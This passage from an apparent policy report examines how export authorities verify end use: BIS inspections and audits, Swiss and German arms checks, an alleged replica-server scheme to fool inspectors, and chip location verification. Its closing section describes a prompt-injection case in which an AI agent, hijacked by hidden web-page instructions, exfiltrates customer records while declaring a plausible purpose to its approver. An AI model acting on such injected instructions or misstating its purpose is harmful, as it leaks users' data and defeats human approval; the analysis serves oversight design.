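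The application's evidence is therefore weakest on the most important question, which is who will use the chips and for what. The buyer describes its own screening and names its own customers. BIS says it will "routinely confirm the accuracy of relevant elements" of the certifications by whatever methods it thinks appropriate, which could include asking other agencies or visiting the buyer. The conditions do not require a visit to the data center or an independent record of who has used the chips. Even a visit might not be enough, because an undeclared customer can use the chips remotely while they stay in the declared building.

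BIS expected the rule to bring in 100 more applications a year and add 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application. That seems far too low for an exporter that must collect supply figures, security plans and customer lists, and it does not include the laboratory's fees. Buyers must also disclose their customers to a foreign government, but the laboratory test will not reveal a customer that a dishonest buyer leaves off the list.

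## Inspections after delivery and what followed from them

In a post-shipment verification, an official looks for the goods after they arrive. This is the exporting state's first chance to compare the declared use with the actual one. The US Commerce Department completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. Of these, 1,786 were post-shipment verifications and only 54 were pre-license checks, which take place before approval. One likely reason for the difference is that officials also check exports that needed no license, so there was no application to hold up. The total number of checks has grown from 1,033 in 2013, by GAO's count.

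### How a Commerce Department check works

If the twenty pressure gauges described earlier had come from an American company, an export compliance specialist at BIS would first have to pick that shipment out of millions of shipping records, using licensing files, intelligence reports and an annual list of priorities. The specialist would then notify the foreign government or the factory, and the inspector would arrange the visit through the US embassy.

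Most inspectors are export control officers who live abroad. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 of these officers, and special agents from the United States covered other countries. BIS recorded 2,988 checks in those two years. If the export control officers did 88% of the checks, as they did in fiscal 2025, each did about 120 a year.

At the factory, the officer looks for the gauges, asks how the factory uses them and collects evidence such as photographs. The officer then recommends a rating, the specialist enters the results in the case system, and a supervisor makes the final decision. A favorable rating ends the matter, but after an unfavorable one the specialist must add the parties to an internal watch list and open an investigative lead, which is a preliminary inquiry that can become a case.

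An unverified rating also puts the parties on the watch list, and the specialist can nominate them for the Unverified List, a public list of foreign companies and institutions whose legitimacy the Bureau of Industry and Security could not confirm. According to the bureau's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), exporters can no longer use license exceptions for a listed company, and they must get another signed declaration from it before shipping goods that need no license.

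Under the same rule, a check may fail because the company is not at its address, because its government does not schedule the visit, or because the company cannot show the goods or account for them. Missing goods are much stronger evidence of diversion than a government's failure to schedule a visit, but either can lead to an "unverified" rating.

### What the auditors found in the files

In the two 2026 audits cited earlier, the inspector general's auditors read files and interviewed staff but did not revisit buyers. Their findings show whether officials completed their work, but provide little evidence of whether a favorable rating was correct.

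The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General examined all 642 post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, a period with 9.35 million exports to those destinations. Ninety-nine of the verifications were still open, and officials had never carried out 23 of them, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million.

Most of the other 76 visits had taken place, but the specialist still had to rate them and send them to a supervisor. BIS guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable visit and five after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year, and eight for at least two years. As a result, specialists had failed to open investigative leads in five cases and to put Chinese parties on the watch list in 13. Those companies could have applied for more American goods without triggering extra scrutiny.

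The backlog arose because the case system cannot send reminders. Supervisors have to open each record to see whether it is overdue, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted both recommendations for closer monitoring. About 85% of the verifications were closed.

For the Russia and Belarus audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reviewed all 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified checks, but only 25 of the 544 favorable ones, which auditors selected by judgment. In 111 of these 157 files, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. For seven checks, the specialists could not find any supporting documents, including the inspector's own report. Supervisors sometimes approved ratings without seeing the photographs or shipping papers. Most of the sampled checks were unfavorable or unverified, so the share of incomplete files may differ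 across all 676.

The follow-up was worse than the inspections themselves:

| Step after the visit | Checks | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Open an investigative lead (required) | 38 unfavorable | Opened 31 and missed 7 |
| Add the parties to the watch list (required) | 94 unverified | Added 26 promptly and 53 late, and left out 15 |
| Nominate for the Unverified List (optional) | 94 unverified | Listed 8; specialists said they should have nominated parties in 19 cases but had not |

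The longest delay before a party went on the watch list was 706 days, and specialists added 19 parties only after the auditors asked about them. The inspector had recommended the company with no premises in Hong Kong for the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors blamed staff turnover for the missed nomination, and BIS blamed the watch-list failures on the workload at the height of the new sanctions. Prompt additions rose from 4 of 29 in the first year to 22 of 65 in the second, which gives the workload explanation some support. But a 2020 audit had already found checks left open for years. BIS agreed then to write proper procedures, but the guides it produced covered only how to enter data.

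BIS replied that the checks worked, because almost 20% of them had bad results. This is a reasonable defense of the visits, since inspectors did find companies that worried them. But a bad result offers no protection until it reaches the officer who will decide on the buyer's next order. Even if an inspector finds that a company does not exist, the next order in its name can still be shipped if nobody adds that name to a list.

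BIS also rejected a recommendation to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. It argued that a target would push officers to rush their visits. The auditors answered that BIS already sets targets in its annual performance plan.

### Whether the threat of sanctions opened Chinese factories

An American inspector cannot enter a Chinese factory without the Chinese government's approval. In October 2022 BIS increased the consequences of refusing. Axelrod, who introduced the new policy as head of BIS's enforcement arm, described it soon afterward in *Remarks as Prepared for Delivery* (2022). If a government has not let a check go ahead within 60 days of the request, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS starts moving the company to the Entity List, which means exporters need licenses that BIS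 often refuses to grant.

BIS put 31 Chinese companies and institutions on the Unverified List on 7 October 2022, and 50 companies were already there. All of them could face the Entity List from 6 December. The inspector general's yearly figures rose sharply afterward:

| Fiscal year (October to September) | Verifications approved for China and Hong Kong |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
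| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

These figures count approved checks, some of which never took place, but the number of completed checks also rose. Axelrod (2023), in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, told Congress that China had allowed no checks for more than two years before the policy, and that BIS completed more than 130 at Chinese companies in fiscal 2023, a record. He said the policy "led directly" to the improvement. Those checks also cleared a backlog, so some decline in 2024 was to be expected, but the number approved that year was still twice that of 2020 or 2021.

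The end of China's Covid restrictions could also explain the rise in visits. China dropped most of them in December 2022, shortly after the policy began, and Axelrod later dated the better cooperation to the end of the lockdowns, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). If the lockdowns had kept inspectors out, visits would have recovered without any threat.

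The timing suggests that the policy contributed to China's cooperation. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022) reports that BIS's head, Alan Estevez, said on 6 December 2022 that China's commerce ministry had already become "more forthcoming". The Entity List threat took effect that day, and pandemic restrictions had not yet ended. Shepardson reports that Estevez later said BIS had removed 25 of 28 entities from the Unverified List after checks in late 2022. Former BIS officials also said the ministry had a history of obstructing checks, so the pandemic is unlikely to have been the only obstacle.

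Neither explanation easily accounts for the fact that, on the day BIS announced the policy, it removed nine Chinese companies and institutions from the Unverified List because they had passed checks. Either those checks were more than two years old, or China had started to cooperate before the threat was public. Estevez said he had seen such changes of attitude before and did not know whether this one would last. A good test would compare 2023 with a normal year before the pandemic, but the audit's figures start in October 2019.

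The policy probably caused much of the increase, and the end of the restrictions probably made it easier to carry out so many visits in 2023. The threat may have worked through the companies, because a factory that needed American parts now had a reason to press its own ministry to admit the inspector and could clear its name through the visit. BIS took another 27 Chinese parties off the list in August 2023 after successful checks, according to Export Compliance Daily (2023).

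Russia faced the same threat and did not give in. BIS first used the new rule to move nine Russian entities to the Entity List because their government had not cooperated, according to LexBlog. By January 2024 BIS had moved every Russian company on the Unverified List to the Entity List, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). But BIS was already refusing licenses for sensitive exports to Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, so the threat of losing American supplies gave Russia little reason to comply.

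The policy can also punish a company for something it did not do. BIS acknowledged in the rule that a company may pose a significant risk because of circumstances "outside of its own control". It reasoned that it cannot rule out diversion at a factory it cannot visit, whoever is to blame for the lack of access. That is a good reason to hold back sensitive goods, though it is hard on a firm that would have allowed the inspection.

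The policy also gave inspectors less freedom in China than they have elsewhere. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for “Win-At-All-Costs” Approach to Preventing PRC Access*, a law firm's summary of a congressional report, says that a check on a shipment to China must take place within 180 days. In other countries, officers can often visit up to five years after shipment. If BIS requested a visit on the day the goods left and China let both 60-day periods run out, only 60 days would remain. After 180 days, a Chinese buyer would also know that the shipment could no longer be inspected.

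### The Swiss and German programs

Switzerland and Germany inspect military equipment after delivery. The buyer's government agrees to the inspections in the end-use certificate before the sale, so officials do not have to negotiate the right to inspect later. Varisco and colleagues describe both programs as they stood in December 2020. The German foreign ministry funded the study, and much of the information comes from officials who run the inspections.

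| | Switzerland | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis, besides the certificate | War Material Ordinance, amended in 2012 | Foreign Trade and Payments Ordinance, amended for the purpose |
| Goods inspected | Finished war materiel, except ammunition | Small arms and light weapons |
| Buyers inspected | State bodies | State bodies outside the EU, NATO and four close partners |
| Inspections | 46 in 32 countries since 2012 | 9 in 9 countries since May 2017 |
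| Full-time posts | One | Two |
| Time to complete one | Usually 6 to 9 months | 6 to 12 months |

Switzerland had the right to inspect for years before using it. In 2005 it emerged that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had passed Swiss howitzers on to Morocco. Switzerland suspended arms exports to the UAE, lifted the suspension in July 2006, and began adding an inspection clause to its certificates. But Swiss officials doubted that inspections were useful and did not carry out any. They changed their minds after Swiss ammunition was found in Libya and the grenades sold to the UAE were found in Syria. The first inspection took place in the UAE in 2012, though other accounts date the program to 2013.

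Swiss officials now decide where to inspect using a confidential matrix that sorts countries into four groups, partly by their record of diversion. They exclude ammunition because buyers use it up, which makes a later count less informative. The cartridges that reached Libya, which helped prompt the program, would therefore not qualify for inspection.

Germany's program grew partly out of the Heckler & Koch scandal. Two officials from the export control office and a German diplomat visit the buyer, usually two or three years after delivery. They compare the serial numbers on the weapons with those the exporter reported, and sometimes take a few weapons apart. Such visits could have exposed the diversion in Mexico, because inspectors would have found rifles missing from the police forces named on the certificates. But Mexico was not among the program's first nine countries, and the certificates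 have included the inspection clause only since 2016, years after the rifles were delivered.

None of the nine German inspections found a violation, but nine inspections are too few to show that violations are rare. If one buyer in five had broken its promise in a way that inspectors could see, there would still be a 13% chance of nine clean visits. The buyers also knew that the inspectors were coming and could have prepared.

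Varisco and colleagues report that buyers rarely refused access to Swiss inspectors, but they give no count of missing weapons. They and GRIP describe two Swiss penalties, the suspensions of exports to the UAE and Qatar. Both followed discoveries made outside the inspection program. By the end of 2020, Germany had not yet decided how to scale its penalties.

Germany considered extending inspections to other equipment. After its trial period it kept them to small arms, which it thought carried the highest risk of diversion, according to *Post-Shipment Control of Small Arms and Light Weapons* (2022), a briefing by the arms-control network IANSA and the Belgian research institute IPIS.

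### Objections from buyers and exporters

Many governments regard a foreign inspector in an arms depot as an intrusion on their sovereignty. The depot may hold other secrets, and an inspection implies that the buyer's signature was not enough. Exporters can also lose sales over the dispute. In late 2019 South Africa blocked arms exports to Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Oman and Algeria because they would not accept inspections, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE reportedly said would violate their sovereignty.

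The South African clause gave officials "access and permission" to visit the buyer's facilities. Defense companies lobbied against it, and a trade union warned that it threatened jobs. In May 2020 the government changed the wording to say that inspections may take place "through diplomatic process". This kept the principle of inspection but gave buyers much more room to delay or refuse visits.

Yet the UAE and Oman had both admitted Swiss and German inspectors by the end of that year, so they did not object to all foreign inspections. One explanation for the difference is that Switzerland and Germany present inspections as a way of building mutual trust and negotiate the details with the host. Another is that a buyer has less reason to accept an inspector when it can easily find another supplier. The lobbying by South African companies suggests that they feared losing buyers this way. If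 several exporters of similar weapons insisted on the same clause, buyers would find it harder to avoid inspections by switching suppliers.

Cost is a weaker objection, at least for a small program. Switzerland runs its inspections with one full-time post and help from its embassies, while its exporters pay licensing fees of up to 5,000 francs per application. Officials' time is the larger burden, since they spend months finding the right person in a foreign ministry and agreeing on where to inspect. Weapons spread across a large country are especially hard to inspect, because the host has to gather them or the inspectors have to travel. Germany found the work quicker in countries where Swiss officials had already explained what an inspection involved. IANSA and IPIS suggest that exporters could save money by pooling resources.

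Some exporting governments doubt that inspections are useful or think they sell too few weapons to need them. Others prefer delivery verification certificates, which avoid the intrusion of an inspection. But these certificates only confirm that the goods arrived, and exporters often receive them late. Officials told IANSA and IPIS of cases in which the exporter was still waiting for the certificate six months after delivery.

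### Which features mattered

A right of access agreed before the sale made inspections easier to arrange but did not guarantee them. The Czech Republic, which makes up to ten inspections a year, has found that buyers sometimes refuse them even after consenting in writing. If a buyer refuses an inspection or cannot explain missing weapons, the Czech Republic stops selling it military equipment and tells other EU governments.

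The choice of target determined what an inspection could find. Swiss and German inspectors visit only state bodies, so they would never visit a front company like Pecos. Commerce Department officers visit private firms, but depend on specialists to sort through millions of shipments and pick the right firms. The US Defense Department avoids that problem for its most sensitive government-to-government sales, such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, by checking every serial number every year. This is practical for a limited stock of numbered missiles in known depots, but not for pressure gauges.

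Delays both before and after an inspection mattered. The anti-tank missile went from an EU factory to Islamic State in about two months, while a Swiss inspection takes at least six months to arrange. A visit that late could discover the loss and affect the next sale, but could not recover the missile. An early visit, however, cannot show whether the buyer will pass the weapons on three years later. Repeated visits would deal with both problems, though few governments have the staff or the permission for them. BIS could shorten the delay after a visit without sending more inspectors abroad.

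The evidence is strongest for a penalty for refusal. Chinese cooperation improved when refusing began to threaten companies that still wanted American goods, while Russia had little left to lose. As with the deterrence condition described earlier, the penalty also has to be likely. Kurland (2024), another BIS enforcement official, reported that BIS added 63 parties to the Unverified List in 2023, including 31 in China whose checks had not been scheduled in time. In the Russia and Belarus cases that year, only 8 of the 65 unverified checks led to a listing, so a company there that ignored the inspectors had a good chance of staying off the list.

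## Staged inspections and evidence the buyer does not control

A buyer can cooperate fully with an on-time inspection and still mislead the inspector by arranging what there is to see. American prosecutors say that people linked to Super Micro, a US maker of AI servers, tried to do this in 2025 with servers containing Nvidia's AI chips (graphics processors, or GPUs).

### Replica servers in a rented warehouse

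In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to send servers to China without a license. Yih-Shyan Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president of Super Micro, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was a broker who worked with them. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations.

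Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order the servers as if for its own use. False documents named Company-1 as the end user. Super Micro sent the servers to Company-1 through Taiwan, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million of them, a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

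According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff noticed how fast the orders were growing, put shipments on hold, and started audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly helped Company-1 manage the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor, and helped produce false leases to suggest that Company-1 had enough data-center space for everything it was buying.

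Prosecutors say that when Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the real servers had already left for China and non-working replicas stood in their place. The defendants staged thousands of replicas during the scheme. In December, the Commerce Department arranged a post-shipment verification, and Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it. They used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers, then packed the replicas in Super Micro boxes.

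Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). A judge will sentence him in September 2027. The charges against Liaw and Chang are still unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026). Super Micro is not a defendant, and it says its current senior leaders did not know about the scheme.

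It is also unclear whether the men fooled the Commerce officer who carried out the December inspection. The Justice Department says only that they set out the replicas "in an attempt to pass" it. The indictment alleges that Sun also made false statements to the officer during the visit.

### Why the inspection was weak

Sun and the other broker prepared for the inspection, so they must have known it was coming. It took place in a warehouse that Company-1 rented, which let them decide what was inside. Because the servers were supposedly in storage, the inspector had no reason to expect one to be running. An inspector in those conditions can do little more than compare the serial numbers on boxes with a list, and a replica with the right sticker passes that test as easily as a real server.

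The approver would therefore learn nothing from a pass, and preparing for the inspection was cheap. If Company-1 had needed 5,000 replicas at $1,000 each (both figures are invented), they would have cost $5 million, or 0.2% of what it spent on real servers.

Switching on a few machines would have been a much better test. If a fifth of the boxes held replicas, ten boxes picked at random would include at least one replica 89% of the time. If every box held a replica, testing one box would be enough. But the inspector must be the one who chooses the boxes, and has to bring or find enough power, cooling and technical help to run a large server.

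A buyer that steers an inspector away from some of the boxes also gives the seller reason for suspicion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that when Nvidia checked its shipments to Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, "we got the impression they didn't want us to look at all the boxes" (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is still investigating. The incomplete inspection was a good enough reason to stop selling, though it did not show where any chips had gone.

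Huang also said that customers often leave servers in their boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. A warehouse full of boxed servers is therefore not suspicious in itself, which makes it easier to pass off replicas as real servers.

### What the cameras added

Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker preparing the replicas before the visit, which is strong evidence of intent. The inspection could at best have shown that the machines were fake, not who had prepared them.

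The camera footage could not show where the real servers were, and it did not help stop the shipments. The Justice Department published stills from it in March 2026, about ten months after the spring shipments, but has not said who owned the cameras. If Company-1 owned them, somebody there could have erased the recordings, which would have been harder if they belonged to the landlord.

Evidence is most useful when the buyer cannot falsify it without help from someone who gains nothing from the deal. Evidence from outside the buyer's company does not always meet that standard. The August audit was the seller's, and the seller's managers were allegedly part of the scheme, much as Heckler & Koch's staff had helped decide which Mexican states to put on the certificates. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, drew a similar lesson in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked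 Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026).

Sellers' checks still have some value. Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold, and Nvidia gave up a customer that was buying billions of dollars of its chips. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are right, the checks there failed because people who wanted the sales could overrule the people doing the checking.

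### Tracing recovered weapons

Conflict Armament Research gets its evidence from the weapons themselves. Its investigators photograph arms that soldiers or police have recovered and note each weapon's maker, model, factory marks and serial number. They then ask the manufacturer or its government who bought it, ask the buyer who received it next, and continue until somebody has no record or refuses to answer. The last recorded owner is the best place to start looking for the diversion.

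The buyer has little control over this evidence. The factory usually stamps the number into the metal and records the sale in its own files, so a buyer who grinds the number off still cannot change those files. At least on the outside, Super Micro's serial numbers were on stickers that could be moved with a hair dryer.

Tracing revealed that weapons had reached Islamic State through trusted buyers. Investigators can also use it to test a certificate directly, by asking the exporting government what the buyer promised about a particular rifle and comparing that with where they found it.

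Tracing works only on weapons that somebody has recovered and let investigators see, so it provides a lot of evidence about wars that outsiders can reach and very little about a guarded depot. Ammunition is harder to trace than rifles because thousands of cartridges share one lot number, and the factory may have split the lot among several buyers. Governments can ignore a trace request, and many old rifles have changed hands without any paperwork. Even when a trace is complete, the weapon has already reached the wrong user.

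It would also be hard to use on AI chips. A smuggled server normally ends up in a private building in China, where no outside investigator can photograph it. A request for repairs could expose its serial number, but a smuggler has little reason to make one. According to *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026), Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

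### Customs and shipping data

An international shipment leaves records with the exporter, the carrier and the customs services at both ends. Analysts compare these records with one another and with the certificate. If one country records sending $10 million of machinery to its neighbor and the neighbor records receiving $2 million, the rest may have gone elsewhere. The difference may also be innocent, because countries value goods and record transit trade differently.

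The same comparison can test a single deal, as with the flights that left Burgas on Togolese certificates. UNITA's suppliers could forge a letter from Togo, but they still had to file flight plans that would get a loaded plane to Angola. This kind of evidence works best when the carrier itself needs the record to be accurate.

Much of the other evidence depends on what the shipper writes down. The brokers who sent Yugoslav arms to Liberia in 2002 described them as mine drilling equipment. Super Micro's servers allegedly left for China in unmarked boxes, so the customs record of that final shipment, if there was one, may not have mentioned servers. The earlier shipments through Taiwan to Southeast Asia would have looked like ordinary trade. Trade statistics also combine many products under one code, appear months later, and at best show which country the goods went to, not who used them.

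Analysts can also check whether the buyer could have used what it bought. Suppose a server cost $300,000 and drew 10 kilowatts (round figures for illustration). Company-1's $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,300 servers, needing about 83 megawatts before cooling. The false leases were presumably meant to show that Company-1 could use the servers. An electricity supplier's records would have been better evidence, since Company-1 could produce a lease much more easily than an 83-megawatt connection. But low electricity use would not prove diversion while the servers were supposedly still in their boxes.

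### Insiders

Photographs and shipping records can only suggest a scheme's real purpose, but insiders can reveal it, as General Bandua did in his account of UNITA's trainees in Bulgaria.

Investigators can also get inside information from what participants wrote to one another. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors describe encrypted messages about how many servers to order, where in China to send them, and how to hide this from compliance staff and the US government. The participants had every chance to choose their words, but they were writing for each other, so they had to be accurate about quantities and addresses for the scheme to work. (Encryption hides such messages in transit, but not from someone who obtains a participant's phone.)

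Insiders have their own motives. A defector may want to damage former colleagues, and a defendant may want a shorter sentence. Sun pleaded guilty under a deal with prosecutors, and such deals sometimes include a promise to testify. The UN panel on Angola guarded against insiders' motives by requiring corroboration.

Many insiders never speak up, or are overruled when they do, as Super Micro's compliance staff allegedly were. Others take part in the scheme. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports that the nine people charged in August 2026 included one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro. An authority can make it safer or more rewarding to come forward, but it can't count on an insider doing so in any particular case.

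### Chips that report their location

A location check asks the chip itself. In the version that most supporters favor, a server at a known place sends the chip a signal, or ping, and the chip sends back a reply that proves its identity. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that officials can work out the chip's greatest possible distance from the time the reply takes, because no signal travels faster than light:

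greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometers away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds and could not have sent that reply.

The check is useful because a smuggler can delay a reply but cannot make it arrive sooner, so a chip can never seem nearer than it is. A slow reply proves very little, since network congestion or a roundabout route could also have caused it. Someone would have to inspect the site in person to find out whether the chip is there.

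The chip's proof of identity is as important as the timing. A chip usually proves its identity by signing each reply with a secret key stored inside it. The replicas in the warehouse had the right stickers but no working chips to hold a key, so none of them could have answered. But if somebody managed to copy the key out of a real chip, an ordinary computer near the server could answer for it while the chip itself was in China.

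Other methods have different weaknesses:

| Method | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | A precise position | Signals are too weak inside a data center and easy to fake |
| Timed ping | A greatest possible distance | The chip must be switched on and connected |
| Neighboring machines confirm one another | That machines sold together are still together | Somebody could move the whole group |
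| Inventory software or video | What the customer reports or films | The customer may control the evidence |

Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the neighbor method, which is less intrusive because it does not determine where the machines are. American officials have also tracked some chip shipments in transit. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, saw this as a sign that even the Trump administration recognized the failures of export controls. Repacking of the kind Company-1 allegedly arranged would remove a tracker in the packaging but might miss one hidden inside a server.

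The most thorough assessment is *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. It judges each method by its accuracy, security and repeatability, and by whether officials can verify the result. The report favors a central ping system, with physical inspections to follow up leads. It expects the ping system to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that the system's significant shortcomings have received too little attention.

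A smuggler can leave a chip unplugged or off the internet. A missing reply is not a useful warning sign, because honest owners' chips are also offline while they wait in boxes. The method is also weak near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a nearby server would need a reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out a move across the border, and the chip and network equipment use up some of that time.

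Cost estimates vary, partly because they cover different things. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early proposal, found a software-only system feasible and relatively cheap, and Transformer cites research by colleagues of one supporter that puts the necessary update at perhaps less than $1 million. CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial", and its recommended system needs servers around the world and inspectors to visit suspicious sites. Location checks have a much shorter record than weapon tracing. The case for them still depends mainly on physics and engineering estimates, and there is little evidence yet about how well they catch smugglers.

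### Where the US proposals stand

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to detect diversion. It was not yet law in early December 2026, when Congress was considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, which almost always passes. Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott first signaled support for a group of chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

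Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists facility inspections and company attestations as alternatives to pings under the bill. An attestation is another signed declaration, so choosing it would bring back the problem the bill is meant to solve.

Inspections under the bill could also repeat the mistakes of the Super Micro case. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a writer with no legal background, points out that the version a House committee passed in March refers to "periodic" audits at the buyer's approved destination but does not require them to be a surprise. Rehman argues that inspections must be random or at very short notice, because buyers could otherwise remove incriminating items before the inspectors arrive. Company-1 allegedly brought items in instead,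 which short notice would also have made harder. The committee's version also gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. CSET sees some value in starting with a choice of methods, so that companies can test them before the Bureau of Industry and Security decides whether to require one.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do the tracking. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it, but the company already sells chips that can collect much of the necessary data.

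### Nvidia's own tool

In December 2025, Nvidia announced software for locating its chips. The resulting service, Fleet Intelligence, was generally available to customers for free by May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia said it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. It also said it would continue its own post-shipment visits.

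The tool covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs. By comparison, Company-1 alone bought about 66,000 if each of the 8,300 servers in the earlier estimate held eight GPUs.

Nvidia describes Fleet Intelligence as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security. How much an auditor can trust the result depends on whether the customer can switch the software off, edit its reports or leave some chips out. The customer can do little to interfere if the chip signs its own report and an outside body checks the signature, but a list that the customer only forwards is closer to a better organized version of the customer's own declaration.

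The CSET paper recommends that one body be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after a resale. It also recommends that an independent third party, certified by the bureau, run the servers that send the pings, because of possible conflicts of interest. Nvidia has an obvious conflict because it may lose a customer each time it reports a smuggled chip.

### Privacy and security objections

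Nvidia has opposed tracking requirements with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The worry about backdoors is reasonable in principle, because any feature that responds to outside messages gives attackers another possible way in. Foreign customers may also doubt that a tool required by the US government will only report a location.

Supporters reply that the bill rules out the worst of this. *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause that bars reading the law as requiring anything that could hinder a chip's operation, such as a kill switch. A timed ping also reveals less than most monitoring software, because it gives only a rough distance and does not need access to the data the chip is processing. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking & Smuggling* (2025) reported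 that Nvidia gave a similar assurance about its own software. That assurance makes it harder for the company to argue that location checks need a kill switch.

The objection would be much stronger against Foster's next plan. He intends to propose licenses to operate advanced GPUs, with a check before a chip can connect. That would make smuggled chips harder to use, but whoever ran the licensing system could also stop a lawful customer's chips, by mistake or on purpose.

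Critics also doubt that tracking suits the way companies build, sell and move chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this argument, and Huang told senators that smuggled chips go astray with "our customers' customers' customer". Resale is a problem for a system that relies on each owner to report the next one. It is less of a problem for a location ping if somebody keeps an up-to-date record of where the chip is allowed to be, because the chip responds whoever owns it.

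Even a perfect location check would miss remote users, and so would a visit to the data center under the H200 rule. Nvidia says it is applying new Commerce Department rules on remote access worldwide, but officials still depend largely on cloud companies' own records of their customers.

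## AI approval schemes that ask the agent for its purpose

Someone who approves an AI agent's actions can rely on what the agent says it is doing, or on evidence the agent has less power to shape. Some approval schemes give a formal role to declared intent, which is the agent's own statement, given before an action, of the goal the action serves. These schemes exist mainly as drafts. Approvers in everyday use mostly compare the proposed action with what the user asked for, and at least one never receives the agent's explanation.

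### From an instruction to an action

Suppose a sales manager wants a quarterly report and gives the job to an agent. The work passes through six steps:

1. The manager types an instruction: "Draft the quarterly report."
2. The agent makes a plan, which is to add up sales by region, draw charts and write the text.
3. The agent issues a tool call, a structured command to another program. This one would send the company's customer table, with 40,000 names, email addresses and purchase histories, to a charting website.
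4. An approver allows or refuses the call.
5. If the approver allows it, the tool runs and the data leaves the company.
6. The system logs the call and its result.

The agent can state a purpose, such as "for the quarterly report", with its plan or in the tool call. The approver may then read it, and the system may log it.

The fourth step is often a series of checks. In the agent-building software from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a request can pass through the developer's own code, three sets of rules and the session's general permission setting before it runs.

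Suppose a manager asks an agent for charts, and the agent requests approval to send out a table of customer records, saying the charts need them. The manager never asked anyone to send out those records. The agent may honestly think the charts need them, or it may have read a web page with hidden instructions to steal the table (an attack known as prompt injection) and given the reason most likely to get approval. The agent would declare the same purpose in both cases, so the declaration cannot help the approver tell them apart.

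### The Intent Declaration Primitive

*The Intent Declaration Primitive (IDP) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes that an agent declare its intent before every action. It is an internet draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. It is one person's submission, not an adopted standard. The draft is dated 30 June 2026 and expires on 30 December.

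The agent must send its declaration in the same call as its request. For the customer table, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | What the agent might enter |
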